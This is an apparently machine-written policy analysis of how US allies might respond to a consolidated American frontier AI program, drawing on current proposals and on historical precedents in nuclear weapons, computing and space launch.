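# How allied governments would respond to a consolidated US frontier AI program

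## What consolidation in the United States would ask of allies

Frontier AI means the world's most capable general-purpose AI models and the work of building them. A few companies, most of them American, do this work. A consolidated US program would be a single government-led effort that takes in or replaces the leading US developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those companies would stop competing, and the program would train the next models. No such program exists as of December 2026, but several people have proposed one, or steps that could lead to one, and it would affect other countries too.

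The allies with the most to decide are the United Kingdom, France and other members of the European Union, Japan and South Korea. They are middle powers, meaning states with substantial economies and technical capacity that are neither the United States nor China. The United States could try to absorb their AI capacity by bringing a firm, its staff or its models on allied soil under the program's control. It could offer them membership as partners, with agreed rights to access, information or votes. It could also exclude them by keeping their firms, citizens or governments out of the program or away from its models. Their responses would largely determine whether consolidation ended competition among Western developers or moved some of it abroad.

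### Proposals for a US program

The best-known proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to report on the security side of trade with China. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which its members approved unanimously, lists as its first key recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as systems as good as or better than humans in every cognitive domain.

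The commissioners attached two measures to their recommendation. Congress would let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give a "DX rating" to items the AI industry needs. DX is the highest priority rating for US defense orders, and suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before others. Neither measure would merge the developers, and the contracts could just as well keep several of them in business. The commissioners don't mention allies in the recommendation, although elsewhere in the report they call for a US-led coalition on trade and investment. The DX rating would still affect allies, because a Japanese or French buyer would have to wait for chips if an American supplier had to fill the program's orders first.

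One legal route to something closer to a merger is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept national defense contracts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a US government that has put all AGI development into one project under its direct control, and sketches how the act might make this possible. The president would order companies to take the project's contracts, then use the act's power over the distribution of materials, services and facilities to steer compute (the specialized chips and data centers that train and run AI models) to the project. The companies would keep their owners but could no longer compete, because nobody outside the project would have enough compute left for a frontier training run. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the feasibility of this approach is contested, especially without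 approval from Congress or the courts. If it did hold up, allied governments might get little notice, since no bill would have to pass first.

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, prefer a national effort modeled on the Apollo moon program, which was public and civilian-led. By their figures, the Manhattan and Apollo programs cost about the same, each taking roughly 0.4 percent of US output a year, or $100 billion at today's scale. They object to the Manhattan model's secrecy. They expect a classified, centralized effort to concentrate power, feed public suspicion, and start a race with China. The United States might lose that race, they argue, because it would depend on how fast each country could build power plants and data centers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting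 AI policy. Allies would presumably find an Apollo-style program easier to join or copy. But the goals Chessen and Martell set for it are national (AGI should reflect American values and broadly benefit Americans), and the diplomacy they plan is with China.

In 2026 the debate shifted from a crash program to public ownership of AI companies. President Trump said in early June that the government might take equity stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public to own half of the large ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that each leading company give 5 percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.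 Reports conflict on whether Anthropic discussed a stake with the government. Adam Thierer, who opposes every version of the idea, cited reports of preliminary talks between officials and both OpenAI and Anthropic in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A month later, PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) that no such discussion had taken place with Anthropic. In October, Ackerman (2026) argued from the left for full nationalization in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, on the ground that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

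Thierer separates "hard" nationalization, or outright government ownership, from the "soft" kind, which covers equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both are equally misguided because officials end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to back. But the two would affect allies differently. If the US government held 5 percent of each company, several companies would still sell abroad, and a foreign customer turned away by one could try another. Under a consolidated program, the US government would be the only American seller.

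Actual policy has gone another way so far. On September 29, 2026, leading AI executives signed an accord on model safety with Trump, while Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In October the White House stayed with voluntary self-policing and launched a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Lau and colleagues, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The assessment is therefore due around the end of January 2027, after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau and colleagues) lists the inquiries that incoming Democratic committee chairs have promised. The list covers AI companies, chips, data centers and the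 White House's ties to industry, but not a merger of the developers.

### The argument for a single Western project

The safety case for consolidation is that it would reduce racing pressure, the incentive to develop faster at the expense of safety work because a competitor may get there first. If two developers are level and one spends three extra months testing a model, the other may release first, so each has a reason to test less than it would if it were alone. Merging the two would remove that reason.

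Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine this argument in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they present as a rough research note. They accept that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but give reasons to expect a smaller gain than it first appears. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several competing projects without merging them. Competition also has some benefits, because rivals scrutinize each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference. On this view, the fair comparison is between one project and several well-regulated ones. The strength of that argument depends on whether the regulation is adopted, and they concede that without a central project it may well not be.

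Their doubts about China go further. They argue that the size of the American lead drives the US-China race, and that a bigger lead would let the United States slow down more safely at the dangerous moment. Pooling all Western compute in one project should lengthen the lead, but China might centralize in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the project back, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project might also become bureaucratic and less inventive. Washington would also find it politically harder to pause a project it had justified as a way to beat China, even if it had time to do so.

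A model's weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough compute can run it. A single project would probably guard its weights better than several companies could, but it would also give China a stronger motive to steal them. In their main analysis, Hadshar and Davidson leave open how consolidation would affect the race overall, though their best guess is that the race would intensify.

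Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralization is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, though they stress how unsure they are. With a single project, no other Western developer would have the expertise and the incentive to expose wrongdoing. The project would also be closer to the US government, and a small group could more easily use it to seize lasting control. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world would have worse access to advanced AI. The project's designers could add safeguards, such as a rule that many companies may adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that a government could reverse such a rule, whereas competing companies share their models because they need the revenue to survive.

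The word "Western" in the note's title covers London, Paris and perhaps Tokyo, and the speed-up comes from pooling *all* Western compute, as though the allies' share would come along with America's. The main text doesn't discuss the possibility that an allied government starts its own project, yet the central claim depends on that not happening. If Washington merges five American developers into one and two allies each found a new one, the number of Western projects falls from five to three, which may reduce racing but wouldn't end it.

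Hadshar and Davidson's own reasoning gives grounds to expect that some allies would start their own projects. They take seriously the possibility that China would respond to a merged American project with one of its own, and an ally that lost access would have some of the same motives, though less fear and far less compute. The loss of access abroad, which they count as a harm of concentrated power, would also push outsiders to build. In an appendix arguing against the view that centralization is inevitable, they point out that if revenues from AGI are more than double the cost of training it, a second project can take half the market and still cover its costs. An allied government could accept a worse return, since it would gain independence as well as revenue. The safety argument depends on whether a newcomer could also get close enough to the American program to make it hurry, which is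 a separate question.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four futures. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards human extinction as the likely default outcome of current AI development. In one future, the "US National Project", Washington races to build advanced AI and to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control of AI as high in this future, and just as high if private companies continue under light regulation. Compared with the private future, the national project lowers the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people get hold of dangerous models, but raises the risk of war from medium to high. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements, but they suggest that someone very worried about racing could see a merger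 of the American developers as turning a race between companies into one between states.

### Why the program would reach abroad

Barnett and Scher's list of roughly 400 research questions includes how a US project could take in other developers, both at home and abroad. The question of foreign developers would come up almost immediately, because the American AI industry is partly foreign. Google DeepMind, a leading developer, has much of its staff in London, and the other leading developers employ many foreign nationals. Several smaller developers, including Mistral in France, are owned in allied countries.

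Washington's legal power varies from case to case. It can give orders to Google, and Google can give orders to its British subsidiary, but the subsidiary's staff in London live under British law and can resign. The British government can use foreign-investment screening to review, impose conditions on or block a foreign takeover on security grounds. The extent of that power is much less clear when the owner is already foreign and only the control behind it changes than in an ordinary purchase.

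The US government can more easily restrict foreign researchers who work in California. Export controls require a government license before listed goods, software or technology go to foreigners, and US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. A classified program would also require security clearances, and unless it made exceptions, it could lose a good part of its workforce on the first day. The people it turned away would need work and would be especially valuable hires for an ally that wanted its own developer.

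The Defense Production Act does not cover a developer with allied owners. The program could buy the firm if its home government allowed the sale, hire away its staff, or restrict its supply of American chips. The program could also ignore the firm, which would make sense while the firm was well behind but less sense if it caught up.

### Six responses

An allied government facing such a program would have six broad options. The table lists each one with the kind of evidence that would show a government had actually taken it.

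| Response | What the government does | Evidence that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Accept absorption | Lets the program take control of a firm, its staff or its models on allied soil | It clears the transfer under its screening law, and staff move to the program |
| Bargain for partnership | Trades something the program needs, such as researchers, sites or electricity, for rights inside it | A signed text with rights it can enforce, and its own nationals at work in the program |
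| Accept exclusion and buy access | Stays outside and pays to use the models on Washington's terms | Long contracts, and ministries that run on the program's models |
| Fund an allied rival | Finances or protects a frontier developer so as not to depend on the program | Money paid out, compute installed, a trained model close to the frontier |
| Fall back on open-weight models | Relies on models whose weights are public, so that no foreign government can switch off copies already downloaded | Public bodies that run such models on hardware at home |
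| Seek international limits on the program | Presses for agreed restrictions on what the program may build, and how fast | A text with means of verification, and limits it accepts for its own developers |

A rival developer and a stock of open-weight models are both routes to sovereign AI, meaning models, computing capacity and data that a state can keep using if a foreign government objects. The two routes affect racing very differently. A government that only runs open-weight models does not compete at the frontier, while a funded rival that gets near the frontier is a new Western competitor of the kind that consolidation was supposed to remove. Absorption, by contrast, removes a possible competitor.

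Governments can combine these approaches. Funding a rival can help an ally negotiate better terms for partnership, and buying access gives it time to pursue almost any other option. But some combinations don't work. A country that lets the program absorb its best laboratory loses the staff a rival would need, and will struggle to get them back. Partnership is also risky because an ally's rights would last only as long as the American policy behind them, a problem Hadshar and Davidson raise about safeguards in general. An ally would therefore want to keep control of something the program cannot do without.

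Barnett and Scher favor the fullest form of the international route. States would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI work, and at some point use it to halt frontier development everywhere. An ally that argued for this would be asking Washington to give up the program's purpose, and would have to accept the same halt at home.

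No consolidated US program exists yet, so the evidence for how allies would respond comes from what they have said and done under milder pressure. Statements about technological independence are weak evidence, because a minister may announce a national champion mainly to get better terms from Washington, or promise voters sovereignty while the ministry renews its American contracts. Spending is stronger evidence if a treasury has paid the money or signed for it, but headline totals tend to include private pledges and funds already promised for something else. Laws are most informative once a government has used them against an American buyer. An unused power to screen acquisitions is ambiguous, since it may have had no effect or may have deterred deals that never became public. New firms are good evidence if they train their own large models, and weaker evidence if they adapt other people's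 models on rented American machines, which an export control could take away.

Data centers and their power supply take years to build, and a research team that can train a frontier model takes about as long to assemble. For the first few years, an ally that had waited for Washington to act before spending anything would have to choose among absorption, partnership, purchased access and whatever open-weight models it had already downloaded.

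## Britain and France after the 1946 US ban on sharing nuclear secrets

The closest precedent for an ally in this position is the British atomic bomb. Britain began the first serious bomb project, merged it into the American one in 1943, and lost access in 1946, when Congress banned the exchange of nuclear information with other countries. Britain then built a bomb alone, and in 1958 it won an agreement that restored cooperation. France also built a bomb but never got a comparable agreement. The two cases only partly support the idea that an excluded ally can regain partnership by building the technology itself.

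### The merger and the ban

In the spring of 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists in Birmingham, worked out that a bomb would need far less uranium than people had assumed. By September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to build one. *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, by the historian Andrew Brown, describes how Britain lost its lead. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had also warned that whoever owned a uranium enrichment plant could dictate terms to the rest of the world, and he did not want Britain at the mercy of even a trusted neighbor.

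Wartime Britain lacked the steel and skilled workers for even a pilot plant. By July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, was telling Churchill that the British research was "a dwindling asset" and that the work should move to the United States. By then the Americans were reluctant to let the British in. Britain might have joined as a near equal in 1941, but in 1943 it had to accept a junior role.

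Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on August 19, 1943. They reasoned that their countries would finish the bomb sooner by pooling their brains and resources, and that building large plants twice would be wasteful. The same reasons would apply equally well to a consolidated AI program. The agreement, which Atomic Archive reproduces in full in *Quebec Agreement* (1943), barred each country from using the bomb against a third party, or telling a third party about it, without the other's consent. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle disputes.

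Other clauses favored Washington. Scientists working on the same problem would share everything, but the two countries would share information on the design and operation of large plants only through case-by-case arrangements. Churchill also gave up any claim to postwar commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. That December the first of 19 British scientists arrived at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb.

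In September 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat, for military and commercial purposes, unless both sides chose to end it. Roosevelt never told anyone in the US government. After he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy of the text, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of it that an officer had flown out from London. Congress passed the 1946 ban without knowing about the wartime agreement, which it did not learn of until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).

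A later promise also failed. In November 1945 President Truman, the new British prime minister Clement Attlee and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation". *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by the State Department adviser Gordon Arneson, describes how the agreement failed. When Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, the American negotiators asked whether they should help put such plants in a country so exposed in a war. Attlee replied that Britain had given up its own work for the joint effort and was now entitled to help. Truman answered that "full and effective cooperation" covered only basic science, and that nobody had said it included plant designs.

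The United States banned the sharing of nuclear secrets in August 1946 through the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The original bill would have allowed some exchange with other countries. But in February news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked on the joint project. Congress then changed the title of the section on "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". The final act covered both civilian and military data, carried penalties up to death, and made no exception for Britain. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

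### Why ministers decided to build

The British program was under way before the ban. The British Academy's *Chronology* of nuclear decisions shows that a cabinet committee approved a plutonium reactor on December 18, 1945, eight months before the McMahon Act. Arneson's account suggests that this decision made the Americans less willing to share. Once the ban took effect, Britain had no alternative to continuing alone.

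In October 1946 the same committee considered a uranium enrichment plant that would cost £30 million to £40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Sir Stafford Cripps, who ran the trade ministry, argued that the economic recovery could not bear the cost. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, had recently been lectured by the US secretary of state and insisted on a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it". The official minutes omit the remark, but Michael Perrin, an adviser who was in the room, recalled it on the BBC in 1982.

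On January 8, 1947, Attlee and five other ministers formally authorized work on atomic weapons in the utmost secrecy. Their special committee met only this once and did not include Dalton or Cripps.

British ministers had several different reasons for building their own bomb. Attlee had told colleagues in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. Bevin said in January 1947 that Britain could not accept an American monopoly. *What's the Context?* (2022), an account on the British government's history blog, stresses Britain's vulnerability. NATO was still more than two years away, so a government that wanted to be sure of a deterrent had to make one itself. Attlee gave a similar reason in 1961, recalling a fear that the United States would withdraw into isolation. Margaret Gowing, the official historian, thought the decision came less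 from any immediate threat than from an assumption that a great power must own every major new weapon.

Regaining American partnership may have been a small part of why British ministers built the bomb. Attlee wrote to Bevin in November 1946 that the Americans should not get the impression that Britain could not manage without them. *What's the Context?* treats the hope of American cooperation as one motive among several, and not the main one. The idea that the bomb could win back that cooperation became more prominent later, once Britain had results to show.

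The program was expensive for a nearly bankrupt country, though less so than its reputation suggests. Peter Hennessy writes in *The Nuclear Certificate* that when Churchill returned to office in 1951, he was amazed that Attlee's government had hidden a £100 million budget from Parliament. Spread over about five years, that was a little under 0.2 percent of British output a year. The same share today would be £5 billion to £6 billion a year, less than a tenth of the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell give as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

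### What Britain got for its uranium

The United States first reopened talks with Britain because it needed uranium, not because of any British weapon. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split newly available ore equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its share piled up while the American program ran short. In June 1947 Bevin complained that the United States had not kept to the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The American ambassador, Lewis Douglas, replied that the new law prohibited a full exchange, according to his report, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*. Bevin's complaint achieved nothing. An American official wrote in a 1948 letter, held in US State Department files, that the wartime relationship had fallen into disuse and that the United States reopened talks when its shortage of raw material became acute.

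The result was the *modus vivendi*, an understanding reached in January 1948. It gave the United States most of the ore and replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to a say over the use of the bomb. In return, the two sides agreed to exchange technical information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. Arneson conceded that the Americans then shared less than the British wanted, and blamed the McMahon Act.

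The exchange soon dwindled. Washington already had what it wanted from the deal, and in February 1950 the British authorities charged Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, with passing secrets to the Soviet Union. A year later, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1951), a member of Parliament complained that no British observer had attended an American atomic test since 1947. Britain had used the leverage that uranium gave it to obtain a promise that was legally subordinate to an American statute.

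### Whether the bomb bought Britain back in

Britain tested its first atomic bomb off northwest Australia on October 3, 1952, six years and two months after the McMahon Act. The test did not restore the partnership with the United States, which suggests that having a weapon was not enough. Britain had matched what the Americans could do in 1945, but four weeks later the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful type, with a yield equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT.

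In July 1954 Churchill's cabinet agreed to build a hydrogen bomb as well. Churchill argued that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power. The chiefs of staff feared that the United States might start a war to forestall the Soviet Union, and thought a British hydrogen bomb would put Britain "on terms with" both powers.

| Date | What Britain could show | What Washington did |
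|---|---|---|
| January 1948 | A decision to build, but no test | Agreed to limited exchange, in return for uranium |
| October 1952 | A first atomic test | Kept weapon designs closed |
| Summer 1956 | Bombers entering service with a few atomic bombs | Decided to share some target plans |
| May 1957 | A test of a hydrogen bomb design at 0.3 megatons, 30 percent of the target | Continued talks on joint strategy |
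| October 24, 1957 | No new result | Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law |
| November 8, 1957 | A successful test at 1.8 megatons | Congress had yet to act |
| July 1958 | A further hydrogen bomb test in April | Signed the agreement |

On October 4, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which implied that Soviet missiles could reach American cities. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, saw an opportunity and wrote to President Eisenhower to suggest that they pool their efforts. Eisenhower gave way on sharing nuclear secrets less than three weeks after the launch, and two weeks before the first British test that worked as intended. In Brown's account, Macmillan's handling of that moment and his wartime friendship with Eisenhower both mattered.

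The United States had also been loosening the ban for years. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed some restricted data to go abroad if the president approved, and Britain and the United States signed a narrower agreement on military atomic information in 1955. Eisenhower had long thought the 1946 act unreasonable toward NATO allies, though Lewis Strauss, his chief adviser on atomic energy, was less willing to share.

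Despite this evidence, the text of the agreement suggests that the British bomb was important. The preamble to *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy* (United Nations, 1959) gives as one of its grounds that both countries "have made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". The phrase echoes a condition that Congress had written into the amended law, which an ally without a weapons program could not meet, however frightened Washington was of Sputnik. In 1959 the United States signed agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey and others that covered training and delivery systems but not warhead design.

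Britain's weapons program probably determined how much Eisenhower could offer. Without it, Britain would probably have got what West Germany got. Sputnik determined the timing, and Britain might have waited years longer without it. Cooperation resumed in 1958, twelve years after the ban and almost six years after the first British test.

Under the 1958 agreement, each side would share classified information that the other needed to improve its weapon designs, and the United States would sell Britain a complete nuclear propulsion plant for a submarine. In May 1959, the two governments signed an amendment that opened the way to trade in weapon components and nuclear material (Macmillan, Hansard, 1959). But the side that held a piece of information decided whether the other needed it, and could refuse if sharing posed an unreasonable risk. Britain could not pass on what it learned to another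 country without American permission. The two governments have kept the agreement going ever since, and IPFM's *US-UK Mutual Defense Agreement (2024)* (2024) documents recent changes. The current American statute still forbids exchange with other nations outside listed exceptions (Casemine).

### Why France stayed outside

France started from a weaker position. Several French scientists had spent the war at the Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, where they learned about reactors and how to extract plutonium, but they did not work on bomb design at Los Alamos. They took what they knew to the atomic energy commission that Charles de Gaulle's provisional government founded in October 1945. Its first head, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a Communist, so the United States had little trust in it until the French government dismissed him in 1950.

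French governments then moved toward a weapon in stages. Pierre Mendès France let preparatory work go ahead at the end of 1954. The Suez crisis of 1956, when Washington forced Britain and France to abandon an invasion of Egypt, increased support for the project. In April 1958 Félix Gaillard ordered preparations for a test in early 1960. De Gaulle, who returned to power that June, continued the program his predecessors had begun. France tested its first bomb in the Algerian Sahara on February 13, 1960.

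Timing explains some of the difference. When Congress changed the law in 1958, Britain had been testing nuclear weapons for almost six years and France had not yet tested one. In 1959 the United States sold France enriched uranium for a prototype submarine reactor, but it would not share weapon designs. France did not test a hydrogen bomb until August 1968, eleven years after Britain.

By the end of 1962, though, politics mattered more than timing. President Kennedy offered de Gaulle American missiles on terms similar to Britain's, and de Gaulle publicly refused them in January 1963. De Gaulle wanted a force that no foreign government could influence, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's integrated military command. British cabinet papers contain almost nothing of this outlook. British ministers wanted a bomb of their own, but most of them also wanted it to give Britain influence in Washington,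 and in 1960 an official study defined the bomb's purpose as a contribution to Western deterrence that the Americans would accept.

Despite de Gaulle's choice, American officials began secretly helping the French weapons program in the 1970s. France got help later than Britain did, and less of it, but it also depended much less on the United States.

Britain's agreement with the United States made it harder for Britain and France to work together, because Britain could not share American information with France. In October 1973 Edward Heath's ministers ruled out cooperation with France on an upgrade to the British nuclear force. Hennessy lists reluctance to leave France as the only nuclear power in western Europe among Britain's motives for remaining one. By then Britain and France each had a reason for keeping their nuclear programs, and those reasons had little to do with the original American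 ban.

### Dependence after readmission: Skybolt and Nassau

In April 1960, less than two years after the agreement, the British cabinet gave up Blue Streak, a rocket it was developing to carry its warheads. In June it decided instead to buy Skybolt, an American air-launched missile. Skybolt was untested, but it would have kept British bombers useful until the later 1960s.

On December 11, 1962, the Kennedy administration announced that it was canceling Skybolt, and Britain had no replacement. A week later Macmillan flew to Nassau to ask Kennedy for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Kennedy agreed on condition that Britain assign the force to NATO, though Britain could withdraw it if "the supreme interests of the country required it". Polaris was a better weapon than Skybolt, but for those ten days Britain's whole deterrent had depended on what Kennedy was willing to sell.

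Macmillan was worried enough to order a study of British alternatives on December 26. Five days later Heath, then one of his ministers, told colleagues that the affair had exposed how far Britain depended on the United States, and that Washington might cancel the arrangement over a strong disagreement. Peter Thorneycroft, the defense minister, replied that Britain could not afford to develop a reinsurance system from scratch. On January 28, 1963, he ruled out further work on one. Britain could build warheads, but after the loss of Blue Streak it no longer had a missile program of its own to turn to.

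The Labour Party promised in 1964 to renegotiate the deal, declaring that Polaris would not be independent, British or a deterrent. In office it kept the submarines. By September 1966 a cabinet committee was discussing whether Britain could still count on American nuclear cooperation if it gave up its own weapons. Britain's nuclear capability had been one reason the United States resumed cooperation, and keeping that capability had become a condition of remaining in the partnership.

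Heath's fear has not come true. The United States supplied Polaris and later its successor, Trident. Britain also kept control over firing the missiles, which mattered most in a crisis. A submarine commander could fire only with the prime minister's authority, passed down a British chain of command. But improving the system alone was expensive for Britain. In 1974 officials estimated that an upgrade to help Polaris get past Moscow's defenses would cost about £170 million. By 1977 the estimate was £810 million, though inflation accounted for a large part of the rise.

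### What carries over to AI

Britain could start alone because its scientists came home with knowledge of how to build a bomb. William Penney, who led the British bomb design, had worked at Los Alamos, and so had Klaus Fuchs. American officials knew that these scientists made Britain the next most likely country to build a bomb, and Congress could not take back what they remembered. An American AI program that turned away foreign researchers would send similar knowledge abroad. But knowledge of how to build a bomb stayed useful for years, since a plutonium design much like the one from 1945 still worked in 1952.

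At the end of 2020 the leading language model was GPT-3, and an ally that spent the next six years learning to reproduce it would have a model that almost nobody would use. An excluded ally would have to keep up as frontier models improved, with fewer people and, unless it spent far more than Attlee's government did, much less money.

An ally building its own frontier models would also depend on the United States for chips, since most of the chips that train such models are American designs and Washington can refuse to license their export. Attlee's government, by contrast, had uranium and could build reactors at home, so it could ignore American objections that a plant in Britain would be insecure. Allies do control some inputs of their own, such as the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Britain's uranium deal with the United States suggests that an ally can get something for such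 an input, but should not hand over its stock in exchange for cooperation that American law can still forbid. The agreement Roosevelt signed protected Britain for less than two years after the war ended, while the 1958 agreement, which Congress had changed the law to permit, has lasted for 68 years.

Britain depended on American suppliers for its Polaris missiles, but it carried them in its own submarines and could fire them without American permission. An ally that held a model's weights and ran them on its own compute would be in a roughly similar position, because Washington could withhold the next version but could not switch off the current one. If the ally instead reached the model through American servers, Washington could cut off its access to the current version too.

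Britain and France both built nuclear weapons after the ban, although Washington had wanted to be the only Western nuclear power. Britain, at least, would probably have built a bomb anyway. Neither ally seems to have made the United States develop weapons faster. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, five months after the first Soviet test and well before Britain's first. Allied AI programs that stayed years behind a US program might have just as little effect on its pace.

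Britain and France did not need to match the American arsenal to deter an attack, because a few bombs that could reach Moscow were enough to make a Soviet leader hesitate. AI has no clear equivalent. A model two years behind the frontier could still run a tax office or help write software, which may be all that some governments want from sovereign AI, but it might not protect a network against attackers who use a better model. It also might not get its owner into the American program. Britain's 1952 nuclear test did not persuade Washington to share its designs, even though being behind mattered less with nuclear weapons than it would with AI, and Britain went on to build a hydrogen bomb.

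## European computers, rockets and satellite navigation built in answer to US restrictions

Britain and France could sustain their nuclear programs without selling anything. An allied frontier AI developer would need paying customers, or a government willing to cover its losses for years, so civil technology is a closer comparison in that respect. Between 1966 and 2002, European governments started three large civil programs at least partly because the US government withheld or controlled something they wanted. France's Plan Calcul, an attempt to create a national computer industry, lasted nine years and ended in a merger with a subsidiary of the American company Honeywell. The Ariane rocket won more than half the world market for commercial satellite launches. The Galileo satellite navigation system now works alongside the American GPS.

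### Plan Calcul

In April 1964 the US government adopted a policy against selling equipment that would directly help a nuclear force not committed to NATO, which in practice meant the French one. It then denied the French atomic energy commission licenses for large IBM and Control Data computers that would have helped it develop a hydrogen bomb, but France still tested one in 1968.

France was also losing its main computer maker, Machines Bull, which had briefly challenged IBM and was close to bankruptcy. Time magazine reported that the finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, rejected General Electric's offer of about $40 million for a fifth of the company and called for "a purely French solution". President de Gaulle later accepted that Bull needed American help. According to Time's *France*, General Electric paid $43 million for what amounted to a controlling interest.

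De Gaulle's government approved Plan Calcul in July 1966. Under the plan, it merged smaller French firms into a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and founded a public research institute now called Inria.

The loss of Bull fits the design of France's Plan Calcul better than the US refusal to supply supercomputers, which is where popular accounts tend to start. The refusal may explain the plan's urgency, but CII mostly made general-purpose machines for ministries and businesses. Officials discussed a very large computer in 1966, yet CII never sold one in the class of Control Data's best. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a history based on the program's archives, cites a July 1965 government note on the problems caused by a massive increase in foreign investment in electronics. The history also places the plan within de Gaulle's Cold War foreign policy, so industrial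 policy and national independence are hard to separate.

According to the same history, ministers had wanted CII to become an ordinary industrial company, but the state ended up financing it, acting as its entrepreneur and buying its machines, much as it would have done with an arms manufacturer.

CII produced working computers fairly quickly. It began by making an American design, the Sigma 7, under license, and developed its own Iris range from the same family. The most powerful model, the Iris 80, reached customers in 1971 and roughly matched IBM's 360/75 and 360/85. But IBM had announced the successor to its 360 series the year before, and CII sold only about a hundred Iris 80s. Its small computer, the Mitra 15, did much better, with almost 8,000 sold by 1985, mostly in France.

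In 1973 CII joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance, Unidata, which soon failed. France, by then under President Giscard d'Estaing, gave up on the plan in 1975 and approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the former General Electric business. French shareholders held 53 percent of the merged company, so Time overstated a little when it described the deal as the second American takeover of a French computer firm in two decades. But France had stopped trying to build a computer industry without American technology.

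The weapons laboratory still wanted an American computer. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* (1976), Henry Kissinger recommended letting it buy a Control Data 7600 as an exception to the 1964 policy. He argued that a refusal would achieve little because the French nuclear program was now so advanced. It might slow the work somewhat, or force the French to combine several weaker American computers they already owned. He also wanted to delay the approval until the French president's state visit, when it could help win French cooperation on nuclear exports, so access to a fast American computer still gave Washington leverage ten years after Plan Calcul began.

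### Ariane

European governments had been trying to build a satellite launcher together since the early 1960s. The first stage of their rocket, Europa, was Blue Streak, a missile Britain had given up in 1960. France built the second stage and Germany the third. The British stage worked on every flight, but one of the others always failed.

The American restriction dated from 1965, when President Johnson told government agencies not to help other countries develop communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat, the US-dominated international satellite operator. France and West Germany ran into this policy in 1968, when they asked NASA to launch two satellites called Symphonie. NASA was willing to launch them for a fee, but only if they were experimental. *Europeanization of Space* (Venditti, 2019) explains that this condition ruled out regular commercial or government traffic.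 Symphonie's managers concluded that NASA would refuse to launch any commercial successor.

In 1969 NASA invited the Europeans to help develop the Space Shuttle. Its administrator had told President Nixon that this could free European money from a "trouble-plagued and obsolescent" launcher program. The Americans wanted Europe to contribute at least 10 percent, or about $1 billion over ten years, which the chief European negotiator thought was roughly what a European launcher would cost. American promises about launches also kept changing. In October 1970 the State Department seemed to offer to launch a European communications satellite unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members objected, but four months later it required two-thirds to vote in favor.

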